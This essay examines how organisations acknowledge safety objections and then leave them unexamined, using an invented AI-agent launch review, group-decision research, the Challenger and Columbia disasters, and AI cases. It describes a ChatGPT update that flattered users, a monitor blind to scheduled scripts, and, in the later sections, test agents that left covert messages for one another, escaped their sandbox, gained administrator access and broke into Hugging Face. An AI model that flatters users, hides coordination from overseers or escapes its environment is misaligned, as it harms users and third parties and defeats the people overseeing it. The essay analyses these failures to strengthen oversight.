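Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent tomorrow morning. A monitor reads the commands the agent runs and raises an alert if one looks harmful. A researcher has noticed that the agent can also save a script for the computer's scheduler to run later, and that the monitor doesn't read those scripts.

| Line | What happens | Move | How someone could still examine the objection |
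|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chair asks, "Any concerns about monitoring before we sign off?" | Invitation | |
| 2 | The researcher says, "If the agent schedules a script for later, the monitor never sees what it does." | Objection, with a reason | Ask the monitoring engineer whether this is true |
| 3 | The engineer replies, "Yeah. And the new alert dashboard is working really well." | Acknowledgement and change of topic | Ask whether the dashboard covers scheduled scripts |
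| 4 | The researcher says, "It can't show actions the monitor never receives." | Objection restated | Look at the monitor's inputs |
| 5 | The product manager asks, "Have you seen the agent do any harm that way?" | Demand for proof of danger | Ask what records would reveal such harm |
| 6 | The researcher answers, "No, but we don't log those scripts, so I wouldn't have." | Reason for the missing evidence | Search the test machines for saved scripts |
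| 7 | The engineer says, "I could schedule a fake harmful script tonight and see if we get an alert." | Offer to examine | Accept, and hold the release until the result is in |
| 8 | The chair says, "Good idea. Let's pick that up after launch." | Deferral | Move the test to tonight |
| 9 | The chair adds, "So we're happy with monitoring, with some follow-up on coverage." | Softening summary | Correct the summary and name an owner |
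| 10 | The researcher says, "Okay," and the chair turns to pricing. | Acquiescence | Message the engineer and the chair before the release |

The engineer was willing to do the test, and it would have taken one evening. The chair praised the idea but scheduled the test for a date when it could no longer affect the decision. The minutes would probably read "monitoring approved, follow up on coverage" and list the researcher as agreeing.

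The engineer's remark about the dashboard was also a redirection, which means answering a question about risk by saying how well something works. The product manager's question was fair. The researcher's reply was the most useful thing anyone said, because it showed that the company had no way of knowing whether the agent had caused harm, and a careful chair would have stopped the discussion at that point.

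### Who feels free to criticise

This researcher at least spoke up, and kept going after the first "yeah". In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what makes people on AI teams willing to speak up. They wanted to observe real discussions of AI ethics, but companies were reluctant to let them in, so they asked four existing teams to play a card game and then discuss how it compared with their usual conversations.

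The four teams had 16 members in total. Two teams were from an American technology company, where one worked on AI hardware for factories and the other gave ethical guidance on the company's products. The third built and evaluated algorithms at a European streaming company. The fourth was a group of activists who campaigned on policing and prison technology in their city. The researchers included this group because it was less hierarchical.

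In the game *What Could Go Wrong?*, one card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players add cards naming a type of user, such as a blind user, or an unusual event, such as locusts, and discuss the harm that might follow. Each team played for an hour and a half. The researchers then interviewed 15 of the 16 players individually, for 34 minutes on average.

Seniority, gender and technical background all affected who felt free to criticise. One very senior participant joked, "I talk about anything", but added that this might not have been true when they were younger. A woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong to her, she wondered whether she was mistaken. Another woman had heard she was "too negative at work" and was saving her disagreements for the subjects she felt most strongly about. A participant at the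 streaming company described large meetings where colleagues greeted a new technology with so many thumbs-up emojis that it was hard to speak against it.

People also considered who else was present before speaking. One player talked about worker exploitation during the game but said she wouldn't raise it in front of managers. The ethical guidance team's manager played too, but the others on the team said they didn't hold back. Their job is to criticise products, which may have made it easier to speak freely. The team also had only three members, so a manager reading the paper could probably have guessed who had said what.

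Participants often described an objection as out of "scope". Widder and colleagues interpret this as a soft way of dismissing criticism, because a group can call something out of scope without arguing that it is false. One participant recalled a colleague raising the climate impact of large language models in a big meeting. She summed up the response as saying that they had instructions to use the models, so they were using them. Engineers sometimes dismissed a problem as an "edge case" that would never happen. If a problem was big enough to threaten the product, people stopped calling it an ethical question and treated it as a product question.

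The paper connects this to *discursive closure*, a term from the work of the communication scholar Stanley Deetz and from later research on environmental standards. Discursive closure happens when an organisation treats only narrow kinds of criticism as legitimate and so rules out others without anyone having to argue against them. For example, a fairness checklist makes it easier to report biased data, but it can also make the question of whether to build the system at all look irrelevant. Widder and colleagues cite a satirical paper about a system that turns elderly people into slurry while being fair, accountable and transparent. In the invented launch review, a checklist that covered only the number of false alarms the monitor raised would have had no place for the researcher's objection.

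The game did widen the conversation. A card reading "Random Crashes" prompted one man to tell his teammates he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. The team worked on physical systems and often discussed safety, but he had never told them this.

Little of this openness seemed likely to carry over to real work. Players said they could speak freely because nothing in the game affected an actual product. One had seen the same thing in ethics training that used hypothetical cases, where people became defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that such games are unlikely to change products directly, though they may help people find allies. One player said she had learned "who my allies are in this fight". The researchers didn't follow the teams afterwards, so nobody knows whether these allies ever backed each other in a meeting.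 Sixteen volunteers can't show how common any of this is, but the doubts about the game are more credible because one of the researchers had helped design it.

### Facts that only one person knows

Objections often depend on something only the objector has seen, such as a log file or a strange test result. Psychologists have studied what groups do with such information since 1985. That year, in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president.

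Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every student read the full descriptions, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each of the four students read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each student. They also read a flattering selection of facts about one or both of the other candidates. Each group still had all the information between them and could have worked out that A was best. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the experimenters had warned the students that their information might differ.

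Discussion mostly reinforced the mistake. In the version that made B look best to everyone, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. Only seven of the 38 groups chose A, and each of the seven had at least two members who favoured A from the start.

Part of the explanation is simple probability. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, independently of the others. If n people know it, the chance that it comes up at all is

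1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, the fact has a 30% chance of coming up when one person knows it, 76% when four do and 97% when ten do. Stasser and Titus also argue that people tend to remember and mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

They measured what groups chose and what members remembered, but later researchers analysed the discussions themselves. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of such tasks, known as hidden profiles, and found that groups mentioned more pieces of shared information than of information that only one member had. The difference was two standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Groups facing a hidden profile were also eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

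More conversation doesn't necessarily help. *What groups talk about* (Marginal Revolution, 2009) describes a separate meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, which found that groups that talked more tended to share less unique information. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), three-person groups spent more of their discussion on facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

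*Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, by Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, found that senior business executives, like students, mentioned common information more than unique information, though apparently for somewhat different reasons. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate, and the groups still did worse than if they had guessed.

An objection can be dropped even after someone raises it. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people partial information and then had them read the record of a discussion in which the group shared all the information. They still hardly ever found the right answer. As the title suggests, people judge new information by how well it fits the preference they already have. Speaking up may also hurt an objector's reputation. The National Communication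 Association describes research in which people gained more credibility from mentioning what others already knew than from mentioning something new.

Disagreement at the outset seems to help. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, reports that among 135 groups, those whose members began with different preferences did better. Stasser and Titus had also expected this but found no evidence of it.

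The researchers designed these tasks so that the scattered facts pointed to the right answer. In a real launch review, a claim that only one person believes may be wrong. The experiments are therefore a good reason to check what a lone objector has noticed, but not to assume that the objector is right.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes testimony from every side of the argument, so readers can follow the objection almost hour by hour.

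The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. On some earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past the first ring. Some of the worst leakage came in January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, when the rings were at about 53°F (12°C). The forecast for the *Challenger* launch was 26°F (−3°C). Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joint too slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

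In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol's engineers presented their evidence to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and at the launch site. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported him.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, did not accept the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by it but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the colder flight was much worse. When others asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't, and said he had been trying to get the relevant data since October. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed,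 Panel Says* reported that NASA officials later said they had rejected the recommendation because the data "didn't hold together".

By this stage the burden of proof had reversed. Before a launch, Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Boisjoly testified that the engineers now had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund also recalled that "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and said it took him several days to realise how completely the roles had changed.

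The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved the cold would make every seal fail, because five of the seals did not fail. The boosters had six of these joints. If, for illustration, each had a one in six chance of failing in the cold, independently of the others, any particular joint would probably hold, but the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%. An engineer who had to show that a joint would fail would lose the argument, even though the launch would probably end in disaster.

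Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified that NASA had asked the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said the break was Thiokol's idea.

Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, began by saying they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad of paper, then stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from earlier flights and gave up for the same reason. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision without polling the engineers.

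When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster said that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The NASA managers had not heard the argument in Utah, so the silence sounded like agreement.

The objection became milder still as it was passed up the hierarchy. At about 5 a.m., William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather but that everyone had settled the matter. The launch director and the two most senior officials responsible for the launch heard nothing about it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

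This case does not clearly fit the definitions of a sidelined objection used here. The participants spent about two hours on the engineers' charts, and the managers gave reasons for their decision. Mason cited tests in which damaged rings had still sealed, and Mulloy cited two tests at 30°F, although neither used a real joint. But Thiokol's final argument relied on the second ring sealing if the first did not, and Boisjoly had just explained why cold might prevent that. The managers overruled him without properly answering his main point, and the officials who had the final say on the launch never had a chance to consider it.

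The simplest account is the Rogers Commission's conclusion that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly says the wrongdoing took place in the private caucus.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that the managers were largely following NASA's rules and customs. Over several years, engineers and managers had come to accept the leaking joints as a tolerable risk, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. People on the call also believed that technical arguments needed numbers, but the engineers were relying mainly on soot patterns and their understanding of the rubber.

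Some of the testimony fits this account well. Boisjoly took his main chart, unchanged, from an earlier presentation on why it was acceptable to keep flying. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before many other launches.

Vaughan's explanation is more convincing for the teleconference than for the caucus. Asking for data was normal at NASA, but Mason had already heard the engineers' case twice when he asked Lund to stop thinking like an engineer. More principled managers might have stopped the launch if the managers simply gave in to a customer, but if Vaughan is right, principled managers who expected the same kind of proof could have made the same mistake.

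### Two promises on the same night

Deferring an objection can be good practice, as it was before the *Challenger* launch. Thiokol first raised its concerns in a smaller call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, thought the right people weren't on the line and that they needed to see the data, so the group put off the discussion until the evening. Thiokol sent its charts, more specialists joined, and the second call began about 13 hours before the scheduled launch. The engineers got a much better hearing than they would have had on the first call.

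A recording of the first call alone could not have shown that the deferral was sincere. Research on the language of meetings has the same limitation, because the recordings usually end with the meeting. It can show how people close a topic, but measuring how often someone returns to it requires an audit of what happened afterwards.

At about 11:15 p.m., after Thiokol had changed its recommendation, McDonald argued once more for a delay, citing the O-rings, the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas facing the ships that would recover the boosters. The NASA managers told him the decision was not his concern, but that they would pass on his points. Shortly afterwards, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager. They discussed the ships and the ice but apparently did not mention the O-rings.

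## Turning a question about risk into one about function or schedule

In the invented launch review, the researcher said that the monitor never saw scheduled scripts, and the engineer replied that the new alert dashboard was working really well. Other redirections follow the same pattern. Someone asks whether a system could cause harm, and someone else replies that it works, that it scored well or that it has to ship on Thursday. The participants then treat the reply as an answer and move on.

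Without that last step, the reply does little harm. If the chair says "Good, but does the dashboard cover scheduled scripts?", the group is still discussing the objection. Redirection therefore works only if several people go along with it, often including the objector, who may not want to seem repetitive.

People usually go along with the change of question because they feel that somebody has answered. The reply is roughly on topic and probably true. It often includes a figure, because teams constantly measure how well their systems work but may not have measured the risk yet. It also bears on the decision the meeting has to make. "Users prefer the new version" is a good reason to release it, and people who came to decide on a release can easily miss that it doesn't address the harm someone has just asked about.

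A reply about the schedule has even less to do with the risk than one about function. But it reminds everyone of a commitment they share, so an objector who persists can seem not to understand the company's situation. This can happen even when everyone is acting in good faith.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through the company's review.

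The review included standard tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Experts also talked to the model in what staff called "vibe checks", and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the results of the standard tests were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. OpenAI considered holding the update back, then released it because of the users' positive reaction. A week later, the company called this the wrong decision.

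The A/B test was a poor answer to the testers because people often like flattery, so users would probably approve of a sycophantic update. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then relied on measures such as the same thumbs-up ratings, so in effect OpenAI trained the model partly to win approval and then took approval as a sign that the training had gone well.

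In OpenAI's defence, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A company would release very few models if it cancelled a release whenever a tester found the model slightly odd.

OpenAI could instead have asked the testers to collect the conversations that felt wrong, and then shown them to its own researchers on emotional reliance and on "mirroring", where a model echoes its user. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the deployment process had no test for it. OpenAI says it weighed the testers' remarks against the metrics, but it doesn't mention anyone trying to find out what the remarks meant. On that account, it acknowledged the concern and set it aside. The account is the company's own, and hindsight may make the warning look clearer than it was, but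 a company has little reason to invent a warning that it failed to follow up.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The company then promised to change its launch reviews. It would treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, and would act on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

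The most relevant change is allowing qualitative signals to block a launch, because this gives a tester's unease some formal standing. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. But the post doesn't make anyone responsible for investigating such unease, so future reviewers could still note it, look at the metrics and approve the launch.

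### Two employees and a release date

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols, according to Business Standard's reprint of the article (2026).

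This is an almost pure case of redirection to the schedule. The executives' reply would have been just as true if nobody had been monitoring the models. The headline's "ignored" is slightly too strong, since the executives replied to the emails, but the article does not describe anyone checking whether the monitoring was adequate.

The exchange is well supported because the reporters viewed the messages. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the two employees, who may not have known about everything the security staff were doing. OpenAI said it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues, according to an AI-generated summary that The Straits Times published with The New York Times article. In the summary, this response appears in connection with security flaws found by outside researchers, and it doesn't address whether anyone looked into the employees' concern.

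A month before the article came out, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) conceded that the company's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on the evaluations that led to the break-in. The monitors did cover many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

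The employees may have had some other kind of monitoring in mind, so this doesn't prove them right in every respect. But it suggests that a first check would have taken little effort. Someone could have listed the evaluations and marked which ones had a monitor running.

### From the first messages to the break-in

The agents had been behaving strangely for two months before they reached Hugging Face. Much of the activity involved Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted internally so agents could install software without direct internet access. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI gives the following sequence.

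| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory, creating an improvised message board | |
| Around 26 May | Used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | An internal team observed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory and scanned the network | After an automated alert, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
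| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had found |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and built a new message board | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | |

The report's chronology omits what the internal team did with its observation in May and whom it told. An independent investigation involving METR, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), covered only 26 June to 13 July. The chronology also gives no reason for the advice on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the on-call staff as "determining" that the evaluation could continue, while the technical report describes them as "advising" that it could, so it is unclear who made the decision.

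Responders to the July outage treated it as a security incident once they found signs of a break-in, and they told Artifactory's developer about the flaw. The report doesn't record anyone asking whether the agents were dangerous and getting an answer about uptime instead. The evidence therefore doesn't support counting the outage as another case of redirection.

The report does describe a failure of communication. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed or grasp why it mattered. The repairs therefore dealt with how the agents had gained access. Those leaders had no reason to ask why agents meant to work alone were working together, though some of the people who had seen the message board may have asked.

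The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying post OpenAI says they "should" have. The company promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

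That last rule is an improvement on what happened on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody thought it needed to stop. Under the new rule, a severe alert would stop the run unless someone could explain the alert. However, the rule applies to automated alerts, so it sets no deadline for responding to an employee who emails an executive with a worry.

### How foam became a maintenance problem

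The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA had come to regard foam loss as a nuisance.

The original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew or the shuttle. Foam came off on most flights anyway, and the shuttles kept landing safely. Technicians repaired the damaged tiles each time, so staff gradually began to call foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning a maintenance job between flights, and the question shifted from whether foam could destroy a shuttle to how many tiles needed replacing. After a large piece came off in 1983, NASA declared the problem resolved once technicians had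 repaired the shuttle, although the paperwork did not mention stopping the foam from coming off.

In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the strike as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers instead assigned an "action" to investigate it, and the deadline slipped until after two more flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s.

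At the review before the first of those flights, a presentation defended flying partly on the grounds that experienced workers had applied the foam. NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same area again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this calculation "sleight-of-hand". The calculation left out three known losses and included the fitting on the other side of the tank, which had no known foam losses. The Board found seven losses in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%.

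While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers and managers asked three times for pictures of its wing. The head of the photo analysis group asked first, on the day after launch. Four days later, a manager at a contractor, on behalf of staff analysing the strike, asked what it would take to get pictures. The same day, Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the analysis team, emailed his engineering managers to ask for help from outside NASA.

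The next morning, the US military began working out how to take the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the team analysing the strike. NASA cancelled its request within 90 minutes of making it.

The engineers wanted to know how badly the foam had damaged the wing, but the reasons they eventually got for the refusal didn't address that question. Ham worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt its science experiments. According to notes the Board obtained, she also said nobody could do anything about damage even if they saw it. A NASA liaison officer wrote to thank the military for its quick response and said the episode had revealed only one problem, poor coordination of such requests.

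A manager then told the analysis team that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was serious before it could get the pictures it needed to find out how serious the damage was. As before the *Challenger* launch, the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but he didn't want to go over his managers' heads, so he showed it to a colleague instead of sending it.

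On 24 January, a manager told Ham's team that the analysis showed possible serious tile damage but no sign that heat would burn through the shuttle. He added that there was a lot of uncertainty. Ham asked, "It would be a turnaround issue only?" and he replied, "Right." The official minutes did not mention the foam.

The managers had given some thought to danger. On 22 January, Ham had asked whether they could say that foam would never endanger a shuttle, and a colleague replied "NO" and explained how it could. The analysis team concluded that the strike was not a threat to safety, and Rocha became more comfortable with that conclusion after talking to the analysts. A manager could reasonably have believed that the experts had examined the question.

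But the team's analysis depended on a computer tool called Crater, which its developers had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches. This piece was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, and the team discounted the result, partly because the tool had overestimated the damage from small pieces. Pictures could have shown whether the team was right. After debris hit the shuttle *Atlantis* in 1988, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. *Columbia* had no arm on this flight, which made pictures from outside the shuttle more important.

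The schedule also affected which questions managers pursued. Ham emailed her boss on 21 January that the earlier argument for flying with foam loss "was lousy then and still is". She had noticed a serious weakness in the safety case, but the Board concludes that she was mainly interested in what this meant for the next mission, because NASA might have had to delay that mission.

### Why figures carry more weight

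OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that something was wrong, and NASA's engineers had film that didn't show the damage. The people they needed to persuade could point to good test scores at OpenAI and, at NASA, to 112 flights without a disaster caused by foam. Research on AI ethics work helps to explain why the testers and engineers were at such a disadvantage.

For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 people in technology, including developers, researchers and activists. Widder also led the studies of software engineers' concerns and the card game. Interviewees often described ethics paperwork as a chore that kept them from their real work. One engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to do the release paperwork for one product and then had to do it for every later one.

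Some people tried to raise the status of ethics work by making it quantitative or automatic, for example through model cards, short documents that set out a model's intended uses and test results. Widder finds that this partly worked, while colleagues tended to dismiss complaints based on personal experience. Widder draws on Sara Ahmed's finding that universities recognised students' complaints only when the evidence "took the right form".

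Objectors in technical meetings may face the same demand. Someone who worries that a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it will be taken more seriously if they can cite a percentage. But the available percentage may measure something narrower, such as how often the chatbot suggests talking to a friend, and the attendees may then discuss only that. If nobody has built a suitable test, the objector has no figure to cite.

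The tools that companies use can reinforce this. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits, including software, guides and activities. Most framed ethics as technical work for individual practitioners, even when they called for involving a wider range of people, and few offered guidance on dealing with power inside an organisation. Such a toolkit might help an engineer measure bias, but not respond to a manager who says the product has to ship. The paper also cites earlier research in which pressure to ship quickly discouraged AI practitioners from raising ethical concerns.

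Neither study measures how much a figure improves an objection's chances. Widder found some interviewees through other interviewees and didn't compare similar complaints made with and without numbers. Wong and colleagues studied the documents of toolkits they collected in 2021. People may use those toolkits differently in practice, and newer ones may be better.

Figures deserve some of the weight they are given, because other people can check them. Widder's example is Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how the performance of facial recognition systems differed by gender and skin type. Testimony to the US Congress later cited it. Widder recommends "humble technical practices", which means continuing to measure but making the limits of each measurement clear. In the ChatGPT review, a slide could have read, "Users liked the update. We have not tested it for sycophancy."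 It would then have been much harder to use the A/B test to outweigh the testers' concern.

### When a functional test is the right answer

A reply about function can be the right response to an objection about risk. If someone doubts that staff could stop an agent while its servers were under heavy load, the best response is to create that load and try to stop the agent. This test of whether a feature works also tests the objection, because the agent will keep running if the objector is right.

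The schedule can also be a legitimate part of the answer. If a release fixes a security flaw, delaying it leaves people exposed, and the group should compare that risk with the one the objector has raised. Once the group has examined a risk, the person in charge may even accept it to meet a commercial deadline. Others may think that a bad decision, but it overrules the objection openly. People redirect the objection when they mention the deadline instead of examining the risk.

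How reassuring a good result should be depends on how likely it would have been if the objection were right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise:

odds after the result = odds before × P(good result if the objection is right) / P(good result if it is wrong)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks there is a 20% chance that an update is sycophantic. A sycophantic update would do well in an A/B test 90% of the time, and a sound one 75% of the time. A good result then multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 1.2, from 0.25 to 0.3, so the company should be slightly more worried than before and raise its estimate to about 23%.

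Now suppose the company tests the update on users who are mistaken or upset, and counts how often the model just agrees with them. If a sycophantic update would pass this test 10% of the time and a sound one 90%, a pass cuts the probability that the update is sycophantic to about 3%. The update scores well on both tests, but only this one should reassure the company.

In a meeting, nobody needs to do the arithmetic. Anyone can ask, "If the objection were right, would this reply be any different?"

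| Objection | Reply | Would the reply be different if the objection were right? |
|---|---|---|
| The update feels off | Users in the A/B test liked it | Probably not, because people often like flattery |
| Nobody is monitoring the models properly | Tests have to move quickly so we can release on time | No |
| The foam may have damaged the wing | Nobody has a requirement for pictures | No |
| The monitor can't see scheduled scripts | We scheduled a fake harmful script and got an alert | Yes, there would have been no alert |
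| Staff can't stop the agent under heavy load | They stopped it at twice the expected load | Yes, it would have kept running |

If a reply doesn't address the risk that was raised, the objection is still open, however true or useful the reply may be. The objector should have a say in whether it does. For example, the group may think that an A/B test would pick up the problem, when the objector expects it to appear only after weeks of use.

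If the answer is "yes", someone should also ask what the group would do about a bad result. The Crater analysis did predict serious damage to *Columbia*, but the engineers already had reasons to think that it overestimated damage. A group will find it harder to explain away a bad result if it agrees before the test what result would stop the release.

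## Why organisations leave objections unexamined

A chair may know the right question to ask about an objection and still not ask it. Checking an objection takes days that nobody planned for, could delay a release that colleagues are counting on, and rarely earns anyone a promotion. These pressures can lead even people who care about safety to leave an objection unexamined.

Several causes produce the same audit log entry, in which someone acknowledged an objection but nobody took responsibility for it. An observer needs ways to tell these causes apart because they call for different remedies. Hiring more reviewers won't help much if managers resent criticism, and a friendlier manager won't help if nobody has time to test the objection.

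### Responsibility without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics, mostly at technology companies. The interviewees said product teams were mostly friendly, and one, whom the paper calls Kate, found that everyone was happy to help. But this goodwill seldom came with staff, money or the authority to require a change. Morgan, a former engineer who had moved into ethics work, said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Sam recalled product teams telling her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

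Product managers usually decided how people spent their time, and companies judged those managers on launches and "North Star" metrics. These are the few figures every team is supposed to improve, such as revenue or monthly users. An engineer who spends a week checking a concern loses a week of work on those figures. Someone once advised Dave, who worked on trust and safety, that getting the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric for ethics would change everything.

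Without such a metric, objectors had to argue in terms of the existing ones. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to find evidence that the company would lose less by slowing its platform down than by leaving it alone. He didn't think he ever saw evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it. Like the engineers before the *Challenger* launch, his team had to prove that harm would follow; otherwise, the company would carry on.

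*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people in the United States who had recently worked on AI ethics in industry. The interviewees also lacked authority over products, but they could get changes made by presenting a problem as one of legal compliance or product quality. Kate did the same in the earlier study when she avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product.

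Framing objections as compliance or quality problems works for only some of them. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", a narrow form of ethics that deals poorly with problems outside those two areas. They also list the difficulty of communicating speculative harms as an obstacle. Someone who thinks that a model may learn to evade its monitor has a particularly hard case to make, because the behaviour may break no law and users may never notice it.

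An observer can test whether authority is the problem by asking who could have required the check. If the safety lead had to ask a product manager for an engineer's time, and the product manager's targets depended on the launch date, getting the objection checked probably required a favour. Another sign of an authority problem is that every objection assigned an owner fit a legal or quality category.

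Both studies rely mainly on ethics staff describing their own influence, and specialists of any kind may feel that product managers give their work too little time. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, and those who agreed may not be typical. The studies are better evidence of how objections stall than of how often they do.

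### Decoupling

Companies whose safety staff lack authority may still have impressive safety policies. Sociologists call this gap between an organisation's formal commitments and its practice "decoupling". The idea goes back to John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt the structures outsiders expect in order to look legitimate, while daily work continues much as before. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who introduces a policy to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to check whether teachers follow it.

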